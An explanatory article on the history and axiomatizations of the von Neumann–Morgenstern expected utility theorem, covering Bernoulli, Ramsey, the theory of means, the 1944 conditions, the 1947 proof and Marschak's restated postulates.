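# The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem: history, original statement and axiomatizations

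## The theorem, and what Bernoulli and Ramsey had done before it

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory about choices among gambles with known probabilities. According to the theorem, if a person's preferences among such gambles obey a few axioms, one can assign a number, called a utility, to every possible result so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added a proof to the second edition in 1947. The theorem became the standard model of rational choice under risk, and much of later decision theory consists of attempts to defend, weaken or replace its axioms.

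### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is a possible final result of a choice, such as a cup of coffee or a sum of money. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities summing to 1. A sure outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. For any two lotteries L and M and any probability p, the mixture pL + (1 − p)M gives L with probability p and M otherwise.

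The probabilities in a mixture of lotteries are averages of the probabilities in the lotteries being mixed. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, a reference page on the history of economic thought, gives an example. Lottery L pays 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and lottery M pays 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In the even mixture, the chance of getting 2 is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.6, which is 0.4. The mixture pays 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with 0.15, 2 with 0.4 and 3 with 0.2.

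This arithmetic treats a lottery over lotteries as the single lottery with the same final probabilities, an assumption that statements of the theorem usually leave implicit. Decision theorists call it the reduction of compound lotteries. For example, someone might have to win a coin toss to get a ticket, and then wait a week for the draw. Under this assumption, she holds the same lottery as if she faced one draw at the combined odds. She may enjoy the suspense or dread it, but the notation represents both situations identically, so it cannot express a preference between them. The assumption comes from treating a lottery as only a list of probabilities, and is not one of the four axioms.

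The agent, meaning whoever does the choosing, compares lotteries. L ≻ M means that the agent strictly prefers L to M, L ∼ M that the agent is indifferent, and L ≽ M that one or the other holds. The axioms in most current textbooks go back to a restatement by N. E. Jensen in 1967, and are easier to judge than the eight conditions of the 1944 book. For all lotteries L, M and N:

1. Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to be indifferent.
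2. Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. Together with completeness, this puts all lotteries in a single ranking, ties allowed.
3. Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M and M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N. Some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle lottery, and some other mixture is worse.
4. Independence: for every p with 0 < p < 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

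Continuity has odd consequences when an outcome is extreme. Let L be two cups of coffee, M one cup and N death. An agent who obeys the axiom will accept some chance of death, perhaps one in many billions, to get the second cup. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, saw some common sense in the axiom but called it mostly "a concession to our system of real numbers", because without it real numbers may not be able to represent the ranking.

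The usual defence of independence treats a mixture as a gamble in two stages. The first draw gives N with probability 1 − p, whichever mixture the agent picked, and in that case the choice made no difference. Otherwise the agent gets L or M, depending on the choice. So the preference between the mixtures should follow the preference between L and M. The argument is good, but it relies on reduction, because it concerns two-stage gambles while the axiom concerns one-stage lists of probabilities.

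HET Website allows p = 0, which must be a slip, because both mixtures are then simply N and "exactly when" would make the agent indifferent among all lotteries. Fishburn, following Jensen, assumes less than the fourth axiom above, requiring only that mixing preserve strict preference. He then has to prove that mixing also preserves indifference, and his proof uses continuity. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which contains a computer-checked version of the theorem written in the proof language Lean 4, includes a separate argument that its coded form of independence is equivalent to the classical one.

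Given the four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) is the probability of outcome x in L, and the sums run over the outcomes. Each sum is the lottery's expected utility. Say that u is 0 for water, 0.6 for tea and 1 for coffee. Then the agent takes tea over an even chance of coffee or water, and gives up the tea if the chance of coffee rises to 70 per cent.

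The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u by au + b with a greater than 0. The drinks show why. Tea has utility 0.6 because the agent is indifferent between tea and a 60 per cent chance of coffee with water otherwise. In any function that works, then, tea must lie six tenths of the way from water to coffee. The numbers for water and coffee themselves are free, so long as coffee gets the higher one. (The uniqueness holds only among functions whose expected value does the ranking. Cubing every lottery's expected utility would leave the ranking untouched, but the cubes would no longer be averages.)

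Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity follow from the ordering of numbers. Let U(L) be the expected utility of L, so that U(pL + (1 − p)N) = pU(L) + (1 − p)U(N). If U(L) ≥ U(M), multiplying both sides by p and adding (1 − p)U(N) gives independence, and the steps are reversible. If U(L) > U(M) > U(N), the mixture pL + (1 − p)N ranks above M when p is close enough to 1 and below M when p is close enough to 0, which gives continuity. By the theorem, a critic of expected utility who accepts the set-up must reject at least one of the axioms.

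### Bernoulli and the St Petersburg game

Averaging utilities is about two centuries older than the axioms. In a Latin memoir of 1738, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), Daniel Bernoulli began with the rule that mathematicians then accepted, which values a gamble at its expected money. He imagined a very poor man with a ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, but a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He concluded that people could not all use the same rule to value a gamble.

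Bernoulli's remedy was to average the utilities of the possible gains instead of the gains themselves, and to value the gamble at the sum of money that has this average utility. He proposed that a tiny gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what one already owns. In symbols, dy = b dx/x, where x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant, so y = b log(x/a) for someone who starts with wealth a. He knew of exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom and so cares about them more than a poorer man does, but he set them aside as very rare.

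Under this law, the average utility of a gamble is the utility of a geometric mean of the possible final fortunes. Suppose a player who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair toss. He will end with 50 or 150, which is worth as much to him as a certain √(50 × 150), or a little under 87, so playing is as bad for him as losing more than 13 ducats. Bernoulli also worked out when a merchant should insure a cargo worth 10,000 rubles if five ships in a hundred go down and the premium is 800. The expected loss is only 500, yet the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. Anyone with more than about 14,243 would gain by selling him the policy, so both sides can benefit, which expected money cannot explain.

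Daniel Bernoulli was prompted by a problem that his cousin Nicolas had put to the mathematician Montmort in 1713. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the nth toss, he pays Paul 2^(n−1) ducats. Paul therefore gets one ducat for heads on the first toss, two on the second and four on the third. The probability of stopping at toss n is 2^(−n), so each stopping point adds 2^(−n) × 2^(n−1) = ½ ducat to the expected payment. Since there are infinitely many stopping points, the expected payment is infinite. Yet Nicolas remarked that any reasonable man would gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats. The game is named after St Petersburg, whose academy published Daniel's memoir.

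With logarithmic utility the game's value is finite. If Paul starts with nothing, his average utility is the sum of 2^(−n) log 2^(n−1), which is log 2 times the sum of (n − 1)/2^n. The last sum is 1, so the game is worth the same to him as 2 ducats for certain. This value rises slowly with his fortune. Bernoulli put it at about 3 ducats for someone who owns ten ducats, 4 for someone with a hundred and 6 for someone with a thousand.

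Bernoulli's logarithmic utility gives this game a finite expected utility, but it doesn't do so for every similar game. If the nth prize were 2^(2^n) ducats, the logarithms of the prizes would double at each toss and the expected utility would be infinite. The modern theorem as stated above avoids this problem because it covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had reached nearly the same idea ten years before the memoir appeared, in a 1728 letter to Nicolas that Bernoulli quotes at length. Cramer first supposed that sums beyond 2^24 ducats bring no further pleasure, which makes the game worth 13 ducats. He then let the value of money grow smoothly, as its square root. The average of the square roots is 1/(2 − √2), and squaring that gives about 2.9 ducats. Cramer left out the player's existing wealth, which was central to Bernoulli's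 calculation.

Neither of them had a reason for the averaging. Bernoulli introduced it as a "fundamental rule", the old rule with utility in place of money, and defended it by how well the results "harmonize perfectly with experience". Someone could accept his logarithm and still rank gambles differently, say by average utility minus a penalty for spread, and nothing in the memoir would show that she was mistaken. He also assumed the logarithm because it was plausible, rather than inferring it from people's choices. Fishburn says the difference is that Bernoulli starts with the expectation formula, while von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944 deduce it from axioms about preference.

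### Ramsey's scale of value

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, came much closer. In his essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published in 1931, after his death, he wanted to show that probability theory is a logic of partial belief. For that he needed to measure how strongly a person believes something. He judged this by how far the person would act on the belief, not by the strength of their feeling, since people hold their firmest beliefs with hardly any feeling.

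The obvious test is to offer bets for money. Ramsey thought this fundamentally sound but inexact, because money means less to people as they get more of it, some people like or dislike betting itself, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. A deeper problem is that a choice depends on both what the agent believes and what the agent wants, but an observer sees only the choice. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs Ramsey's solution step by step.

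It begins with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity makes no difference by itself to anything the agent cares about. A dust storm on Mars might serve. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow tomorrow, and P is ethically neutral. Offer two prospects: sun if P is true and snow if it is false, or the same with sun and snow swapped. If the agent is indifferent between them, Ramsey concludes that the agent believes P to degree one half. Write b for the degree of belief in P and v for value. If the agent goes by expected value, then indifference means

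b·v(sun) + (1 − b)·v(snow) = b·v(snow) + (1 − b)·v(sun),

and since sun and snow differ in value, b must be ½. The calculation gives disbelief in P the weight 1 − b. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, Ramsey's definitions presuppose this, although it is itself one of the laws of probability.

Such a P lets an observer compare differences of value. Suppose an agent is indifferent between "A if P, D if not" and "B if P, C if not", where A, B, C and D are prospects. Each prospect has weight one half, so v(A) + v(D) = v(B) + v(C), and hence v(A) − v(B) = v(C) − v(D). One indifference is therefore enough to show that the two differences are equal, without asking the agent how intense any desire is.

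Equal steps in value can be used to build a numerical scale. If sun has the value 1 and snow the value 0, then a prospect, perhaps cloud, that the agent finds exactly as good as "sun if P, snow if not" has the value ½. The prospect midway between cloud and snow gets ¼, and so on, as finely as one likes. The same method extends the scale beyond sun and snow, so a prospect so good that sun lies midway between it and snow gets the value 2.

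Degrees of belief in everything else now follow from betting odds, with the stakes in units of value where the older method had money. Let Q be any proposition, such as that Labour wins the next election. If the agent is indifferent between Z for certain and "X if Q, Y if not", the degree of belief in Q is

(v(Z) − v(Y)) / (v(X) − v(Y)).

An agent who is indifferent between a sure prospect of value ¾ and one worth 1 if Labour wins and 0 if it doesn't believes to degree ¾ that Labour will win. The proposition that Labour wins need not be ethically neutral, so the values 1 and 0 must include whatever Labour's winning or losing is itself worth to the agent.

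Ramsey listed axioms on preference under which a scale of value should exist, among them that every pair of prospects has a midpoint and that the results do not depend on which half-believed proposition one uses. He then asserted that values correspond to real numbers, but only sketched why. Filling in the detail, he wrote, would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley completes the argument with the theory of measurement that goes back to the German mathematician Otto Hölder. The axioms make differences of value behave like differences of length, so Hölder's results show that they can be measured with real numbers. Ramsey stated no uniqueness theorem, though he relied on one, and he listed an "Archimedean axiom" without spelling out its content. He did prove that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, but that proof requires, at every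 level of value, one world in which a given proposition is true and another in which it is false. Bradley argues that this requirement is inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework, and offers a repair. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the theorem "somewhat incomplete", which seems fair.

The neutral propositions are a weak spot. The fall of a coin matters to anyone with a bet on it, so strictly speaking no proposition is neutral towards every prospect. Bradley answers that P need only be neutral towards other propositions, and that good approximations are easy to find. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worried instead that people will take "sun if the coin lands heads, snow if tails" as a real option only if they are persuaded that somebody can bring it about, and that persuading them changes the beliefs being measured. Bradley replies that one can ask people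 which prospect they would prefer to be true. This brings back some of the introspection that Ramsey distrusted, though only about preferences.

As a forerunner of the 1944 theorem, Ramsey's method has a more serious limit. Every step makes sense only if people choose what has the best expected consequences, a rule Ramsey adopted as "a useful approximation to the truth" and did not argue for. Bradley doubts that anyone would accept the axioms as principles of rational preference without already accepting expected utility. This is slightly unfair to Ramsey. For prospects that depend on a proposition believed to degree one half, his axioms, once somebody completes the proof, do yield averaging from preferences alone. For other prospects, averaging holds almost by definition, since Ramsey defines the degree of belief as whatever weight makes the average come out right. His substantive assumption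 there, which he stated, is that the weight is the same whichever X, Y and Z one uses to find it. Ramsey was also attempting more than von Neumann and Morgenstern, because he had to derive probabilities from the agent's choices, while they took probabilities as given. Few people took up his method. The statistician Leonard Savage, who built his own theory of subjective probability in 1954, remarked then that Ramsey's essays had had little influence.

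### Nagumo, Kolmogorov and the theory of means

Meanwhile, mathematicians studying averages had worked out something very close to the theorem. Fishburn and Wakker suggest in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that Mitio Nagumo and Andrei Kolmogorov, in separate papers of 1930, may have been the first to do the mathematics of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility.

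Their question was which functions deserve the name of a mean. A mean turns a list of numbers into a single number between the smallest and the largest, and the order of the list does not matter. The condition that does the work is associativity: if one replaces some of the numbers by their own mean, repeated as often as needed, the mean of the whole list stays the same. The geometric mean of 2, 8 and 32 is 8. The geometric mean of 2 and 8 is 4, and the list 4, 4, 32 still has geometric mean 8. The median fails the test. The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, but putting 5 and 5 in the place of 1 and 9 moves it to 5. Nagumo and Kolmogorov proved that, under suitable conditions of regularity, every associative mean has the form

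M(x₁, …, xₙ) = u⁻¹((u(x₁) + … + u(xₙ))/n)

for some continuous, strictly increasing function u. One transforms the numbers by u, takes the ordinary average, and transforms back. With u(x) = x this is the arithmetic mean, and with u(x) = log x the geometric mean, which was Bernoulli's rule for valuing a gamble. Cramer's rule is the case u(x) = √x.

The result about means applies to choices if the list is treated as a lottery in which each of the n sums of money has probability 1/n, and the mean as the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the agent finds exactly as good. Repeating entries in the list gives any rational probability, and continuity covers the irrational ones. The formula then gives the certainty equivalent as the sum whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. Associativity becomes the principle that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good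 leaves its value unchanged, which is the independence condition stated for indifference. Bernoulli had assumed that utilities should be averaged, but here the averaging follows from associativity, which can be stated without reference to utility or expectation.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti came nearer still in 1931. He worked with probability distributions directly, and his condition was that if F and G have the same mean, then so do αF + (1 − α)H and αG + (1 − α)H. This is the independence axiom for indifference in different notation. Muliere and Parmigiani (1993), in *Utility and Means in the 1930s*, also connect these results with Ramsey and with von Neumann and Morgenstern. The results all concern real numbers, such as sums of money, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's outcomes can be anything an agent can rank. In 1931 de Finetti also published a first version of his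 famous argument that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. But Fishburn and Wakker note that he did not mention that his work on means had any bearing on decisions under risk.

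## The 1944 axioms and the 1947 proof

While de Finetti and the others were developing the theory of means, economists were giving up numerical utility. Nineteenth-century economists had thought of utility as an amount of satisfaction, but nobody had found a way to measure it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, describes the challenge from ordinalists such as the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who held that people's choices are the only secure foundation for judgements about utility. Someone who chooses tea over coffee shows which she likes better, but not by how much. According to *Expected utility* (2002), economists replaced utility with preferences during the 1930s and 1940s.

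Their main tool was the indifference curve, which joins all the bundles of goods that a consumer finds equally good. Suppose that x apples and y loaves have utility xy. Then 3 apples and 4 loaves lie on the same curve as 2 apples and 6 loaves. Squaring every utility, or taking its square root, doesn't change the curves or what the consumer buys at any prices. But it does change how much utility each further apple adds. With xy, each adds the same amount as the one before, with (xy)² it adds more, and with √(xy) it adds less. So if only the ranking matters, the old law that each further apple adds less utility has no content. Bernoulli's explanation of insurance then fails too, because it relied on a similar law for money.

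Utility that only ranks outcomes is called ordinal, and its averages are not meaningful. If milk has utility 0, coffee 0.6 and tea 1, an even chance of tea or milk averages 0.5, less than coffee. Squaring these utilities keeps the three drinks in the same order but lowers coffee to 0.36, while the gamble still averages 0.5 and so now ranks above coffee. This is a serious problem for a theory of games, because players often do best to choose their moves at random. In matching pennies, for example, a player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices. When players randomize, the result of a strategy is a lottery, and the theory has to compare lotteries by their average utilities.

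In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern first took what they called a "mainly opportunistic" standpoint on utility. They simply assumed that everyone in the economy wants money, and that this money is divisible, transferable and identical in quantity with whatever satisfaction people seek. Most of the book needs this assumption. Sections 3.1 to 3.5 defend one part of it, the idea that utility is a number.

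### Heat and centres of gravity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began their defence by conceding that all measurement rests on some immediate sensation, and that for utility this is the sensation of preferring one thing to another, which by itself gives only an order. They thought that the theory of heat had begun in the same position. People could feel that one body was warmer than another but could not express by how much. Physicists eventually found that they needed two numbers, quantity of heat and temperature, which nobody could have foreseen from the sensation of warmth. Precise measurements of heat were "the outcome and not the antecedents of the mathematical theory". An economist who declares utility unmeasurable because no one has yet measured it may therefore be making the mistake that a sceptic about temperature would have made before thermometers.

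That only shows that measurement might be possible. To get further, von Neumann and Morgenstern asked their readers to imagine someone who can compare any two events, and also gambles between events. Suppose she likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk. Economists had no observation that would show whether she prefers coffee to milk by more than she prefers tea to coffee. Von Neumann and Morgenstern offer her a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that a chance device will fill with tea or milk, at even odds. If she takes the coffee, they count the step from milk to coffee as the larger one. As in Ramsey's method, she never has to judge the size of a preference.

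With other odds, the method gives numerical utilities. If a person is indifferent between one unit of a good and a gamble that gives two units with probability α and nothing otherwise, then one unit has α times the utility of two, with the utility of getting nothing set at zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used another analogy from physics to explain why this should count as measurement. Two weights on a light rod have a centre of gravity, which one can find by balancing the rod. If the weights are equal and lie at 10 and 20 centimetres, the centre is at 15. It is still midway between the two readings if one measures in inches, or from the other end of the room. But the rule fails if one squares the readings, because the centre is then at 225, while the average of 100 and 400 is 250. A "natural" operation like this, which people can carry out and observe, therefore limits the scales that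 one may use.

Temperature went through a similar narrowing. While people knew only warmer and colder, any scale with the right order was as good as any other. Gas thermometers left only the zero and the unit open, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero too. Pareto had pointed out that one could narrow the scales of utility equally far by comparing differences of utility, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe such comparisons reliably. They proposed mixing instead. A mixture of two prospects with probabilities α and 1 − α behaves like the centre of gravity of two points with those weights, and its place in the person's ranking is something she can report. Utility then reaches the stage of the gas thermometer, with zero and unit still free. (The book's name for a positive affine transformation is linear transformation.)

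Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical probabilities to construct a numerical utility. They interpreted probabilities as long-run frequencies because subjective estimates would not give them a firm enough basis. In a footnote, they added that readers who dislike frequencies can axiomatize probability and preference together, but they left this for another occasion. Ramsey had already attempted it, and Savage did it in full in 1954. The choice of interpretation makes little difference to the 1944 theory, since the proof uses the probability α only as a number between 0 and 1.

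Von Neumann and Morgenstern also argued against indifference curves. They said that a person who cannot compare every pair of alternatives has no indifference curves, and that one who can has a numerical utility, which makes the curves superfluous. The second claim does not follow, because the curves require her to compare only bundles of goods, while the numerical utility requires her to compare gambles as well and to satisfy further axioms. A shopper might have firm preferences between apples and loaves but none about a 37 per cent chance of apples. The book's claim that the extra assumptions are modest is more defensible, but one can judge it only by examining them.

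### The eight conditions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted few axioms, each with an intuitive meaning that a reader could judge directly. They start from a set U of objects u, v, w and so on, which they call utilities. Each utility stands for a prospect as the agent values it, so two prospects that she finds equally good count as the same member of U. The set has a relation u > v, meaning that u is preferable to v, and an operation that combines u, v and a number α into a member of U, written αu + (1 − α)v. At this stage, the utilities are not numbers and the plus sign does not mean addition. In the conditions below, α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

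- (3:A:a) For any u and v, exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds. The agent can compare everything.
- (3:A:b) If u > v and v > w, then u > w. Preference is transitive.
- (3:B:a) If u < v, then u < αu + (1 − α)v. Any chance of something better is an improvement.
- (3:B:b) If u > v, then u > αu + (1 − α)v. Any chance of something worse makes a prospect worse.
- (3:B:c) If u < w < v, then αu + (1 − α)v < w for some α. However good v is, a small enough chance of it will not lift u above w.
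- (3:B:d) If u > w > v, then αu + (1 − α)v > w for some α. However bad v is, a small enough chance of it will not drag u below w.
- (3:C:a) αu + (1 − α)v = (1 − α)v + αu. It does not matter which part of a mixture one names first.
- (3:C:b) α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)v = γu + (1 − γ)v, where γ = αβ. Two draws are worth the same as one draw at the combined odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern based (3:B:a) and (3:B:b) on the fact that only one of the two outcomes can happen. Bread may be worth more with butter than without it, but a person who draws from a lottery between bread and butter gets only one of them, so neither can raise or lower the value of the other.

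Most of this list corresponds to the four modern axioms. The two (3:A) conditions are completeness and transitivity, with equality in place of indifference. Together, (3:B:c) and (3:B:d) are the continuity axiom, one condition for each of its two probabilities. The (3:C) conditions have no counterpart among the four because both follow from arithmetic when lotteries are lists of probabilities. In 1944 they had to be assumed because mixing was an unspecified operation. (3:C:b) covers only the special case of reducing compound lotteries in which the second draw involves the same two prospects as the first.

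That leaves (3:B:a) and (3:B:b), which are the closest on the list to the independence axiom and follow from it. If L ≻ M, mixing both lotteries with M gives pL + (1 − p)M ≻ M by independence. But the book's conditions involve only two prospects at a time, whereas independence allows any third lottery N in the mixture. None of the eight axioms is independence, yet anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys it. The assumption entered with the decision to treat equally good prospects as one member of U, which readers took some years to notice. Fishburn (1989), in *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, re-examined the book's passages on utility partly because misleading statements about the theory were still appearing.

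### The proof

In the first edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern promised to publish a proof in a periodical, but they found it more convenient to include it in the second edition as an appendix, "The axiomatic treatment of utility". They had also planned appendices on the location of industries and on games with four and five players, but dropped them because of the pressure of other work.

The task is to find a function φ that assigns a number to each member of U and has two properties. First, φ(u) > φ(v) whenever u > v. Second, φ(αu + (1 − α)v) = αφ(u) + (1 − α)φ(v), where the plus sign on the right is ordinary addition.

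The proof begins with two members of U, say milk and tea, where tea is better. The first step is to show that a mixture of them gets better as the chance of tea rises, which needs proof because it is not among the eight conditions. Compare a 60 per cent chance of tea with a 30 per cent chance, with milk otherwise in both cases. The 60 per cent gamble is better than milk by (3:B:a), so it is also better than an even chance of itself or milk by (3:B:b). That even chance is the 30 per cent gamble by (3:C:b). For general chances α < β, a chance of α/β replaces the even chance. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof that has this step as its first lemma and includes a part on the system U. The version in *From Axioms to Algorithms* starts from the four modern axioms instead.

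The proof next shows that any outcome ranked between milk and tea, such as coffee, is exactly as good as some gamble between the two. Suppose no chance of tea makes the gamble exactly as good as coffee. Then every chance of tea gives a gamble that is either worse or better than coffee. By (3:B:c) some chances give a worse gamble, and by (3:B:d) some give a better one. Since a higher chance of tea always makes the gamble better, all the chances that give a worse gamble are lower than all those that give a better one, and a single number α₀ separates them.

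The gamble at α₀ must be worse or better than coffee. If it is worse, coffee lies between it and tea, so by (3:B:c) mixing in a small enough chance of tea gives a gamble still worse than coffee. By (3:C:b) this new gamble is again a mixture of milk and tea, with a chance of tea above α₀. But every chance above α₀ was supposed to give a gamble better than coffee. If the gamble at α₀ is better than coffee, (3:B:d) leads to the same kind of contradiction. So some chance of tea matches coffee, and only one can, because a higher chance would give a better gamble and a lower chance a worse one.

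This chance is the utility. If coffee ∼ 0.6 tea + 0.4 milk, then coffee has utility 0.6 on a scale where milk has 0 and tea has 1. Everything ranked between milk and tea gets a number in the same way, and better things get higher numbers.

The scale so far stops at tea. Suppose the agent prefers champagne to tea, and tea ∼ 0.5 champagne + 0.5 milk. On a scale from milk at 0 to champagne at 1, tea is at 0.5. Doubling every number returns tea to 1 and puts champagne at 2. Coffee must also return to 0.6. It is as good as a 60 per cent chance of tea with milk otherwise, and tea is as good as an even chance of champagne or milk. By (3:C:b), coffee is therefore as good as a 30 per cent chance of champagne with milk otherwise. This puts it at 0.3 on the wider scale, which doubles to 0.6.

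The same method extends the scale below milk. If milk ∼ 0.5 tea + 0.5 vinegar, vinegar has the value −1. One can measure any member of U on an interval that contains it, milk and tea, then adjust the zero and the unit so that milk is 0 and tea is 1. The result does not depend on the interval, because any two such intervals fit inside a wider one, and both give the same value as the wider one. φ is therefore defined on all of U, even if U has no best or worst member. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, avoids this step by starting from a finite set of prizes, which always has a best and a worst.

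So far the averaging property is clear only for mixtures of the two ends of a scale, but any two members of U can serve as the ends of a scale. On the scale from coffee to tea, a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of tea and coffee otherwise sits a quarter of the way up. This scale differs from φ only in its zero and unit, so under φ the gamble sits a quarter of the way from coffee's 0.6 to tea's 1, at 0.7, which is the weighted average. The remaining case is a mixture of u with itself, which should give u. This is not one of the eight conditions, but it follows from them. If some such mixture were better than u, the mixtures of u with itself would improve as the first weight rose, but by (3:C:a) the weights ⅓ and ⅔ give the same result. A mixture worse than u is impossible for a similar reason.

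Lotteries with more than two outcomes need nothing new, because one can build them two prospects at a time. For example, a lottery that gives tea with probability 0.5, coffee with probability 0.3 and milk with probability 0.2 is an even mixture of tea and a second lottery, which gives coffee with probability 0.6 and milk with probability 0.4. The second lottery has utility 0.36, so the whole has utility 0.68, which equals the sum of the three drinks' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

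Uniqueness follows as it did for water, tea and coffee. Once milk is assigned 0 and tea 1, the agent's indifferences fix every other number. Champagne's must be 2, for example, because half of it has to equal tea's. Any two functions that preserve both the ranking and the averages therefore differ only by a positive affine transformation.

In the concluding remarks of the appendix, von Neumann and Morgenstern considered which axioms a richer theory might have to give up. They considered (3:C:b) the critical one, because they thought a liking or dislike for gambling itself could enter the theory only if that axiom were abandoned or radically changed. Without (3:C:b), a 30 per cent chance of tea need not be the same as an even chance of a 60 per cent chance of tea, so even the first step of the proof fails, and the scale from milk to tea need not agree with the scale from milk to champagne.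 Von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped that someone would find a satisfactory calculus without the axiom, though they expected the mathematics to be hard.

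## The restatements by Marschak, Nash, and Herstein and Milnor

Readers who took the eight conditions of 1944 as statements about lotteries met a puzzle, because on that reading the conditions do not yield expected utility. Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. An agent also gives each outcome a weight, 1 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, and values a lottery at

V = Σ pwu / Σ pw,

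where p is an outcome's probability, w its weight and u its utility. If a and b are the probabilities of A and B, this comes to (a + b)/(1 + b).

Since V assigns every lottery a number, the ranking is complete and transitive. It is continuous because a small change in the probabilities changes V only slightly. The V of a mixture is a weighted average of the V of its parts, so a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks between them, as (3:B:a) and (3:B:b) require. The two (3:C) conditions hold for any lists of probabilities.

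B has the value 0.5, and so does an even chance of A or C, so B ∼ ½A + ½C. Mixing each of these half and half with A gives two new lotteries. The first is an even chance of A or B, which has the value 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The second is a 75 per cent chance of A with C otherwise, which has the value 0.75, so the agent is no longer indifferent. No choice of utilities can represent her ranking by expected utility, because her original indifference would put B's utility exactly halfway between those of A and C, and the two new lotteries would then have the same expected utility.

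### How the 1944 book assumed independence

The 1947 proof is nevertheless correct. When it widens the scale from tea to champagne, it takes a gamble on tea and replaces the tea with an equally good gamble on champagne. If the tea and the champagne gamble are the same member of U, this only replaces a thing with itself. If they are different lotteries that the agent likes equally, the replacement is a substantial assumption, and V violates it.

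The members of U are best understood as indifference classes, each containing all the lotteries that the agent finds exactly as good as a given one. To mix two classes, one takes a lottery from each, mixes them, and looks up the class of the result. This gives a definite answer only if it does not matter which lotteries one takes. In other words, whenever L ∼ M,

pL + (1 − p)N ∼ pM + (1 − p)N,

which is the independence axiom for indifference. Fishburn and Wakker find the step in a passage where von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that people can combine events with probabilities, and continue: "And therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them". The "therefore" needs independence.

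Some quantities allow this kind of substitution. The mass of two joined objects stays the same if one swaps either object for another of equal mass, though people had to learn this from experience. Octane numbers don't allow it. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, mentions a report that two different gasolines, each with octane number 100, can blend into one with octane number 105. Blending either gasoline with itself still gives 100, so the octane numbers of two gasolines don't determine the octane number of their blend. Anyone who mixes indifference classes assumes that preferences behave like masses in this respect.

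Norman Dalkey explained this in a memorandum for the RAND Corporation in December 1949. He suggested reading the book's utilities as indifference classes, and added that this strictly required another axiom, that replacing an object in a gamble with an equally good one leaves the gamble's utility unchanged. Hardly anyone noticed the memorandum. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud made the point in print in 1952, in a one-page note in *Econometrica*.

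### Marschak's postulates and Nash's assumptions

By then the axiom itself had been in print for two years. The economist Jacob Marschak worked at the Cowles Commission, a centre for mathematical economics. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, started from lotteries, since one can offer people a lottery but not an indifference class. He pictured each lottery as a point in space. With three outcomes the points fill a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes. He restated his four postulates in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?* (1951):

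- I. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all lotteries.
- II. If L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- III. Among the lotteries that give every outcome a positive probability, at least two are not equally good.
- IV. If L ∼ M, then pL + (1 − p)N ∼ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p strictly between 0 and 1.

The other postulates are not enough without Postulate III, though it looks like a formality. Suppose an agent ranks certain coffee first, certain water last, and all gambles between the two as equally good. She satisfies I, II and IV, but under expected utility a gamble must improve as the chance of coffee rises. Postulate III excludes her because she is indifferent among all the lotteries in which both drinks have a positive probability.

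Postulate IV excludes V because it requires the indifference lines in Marschak's triangle to be parallel. The lotteries with V = k lie on the line a = k − (1 − k)b, whose slope depends on k. The agent's indifference lines are therefore straight but not parallel, and if extended they all meet at a point outside the triangle.

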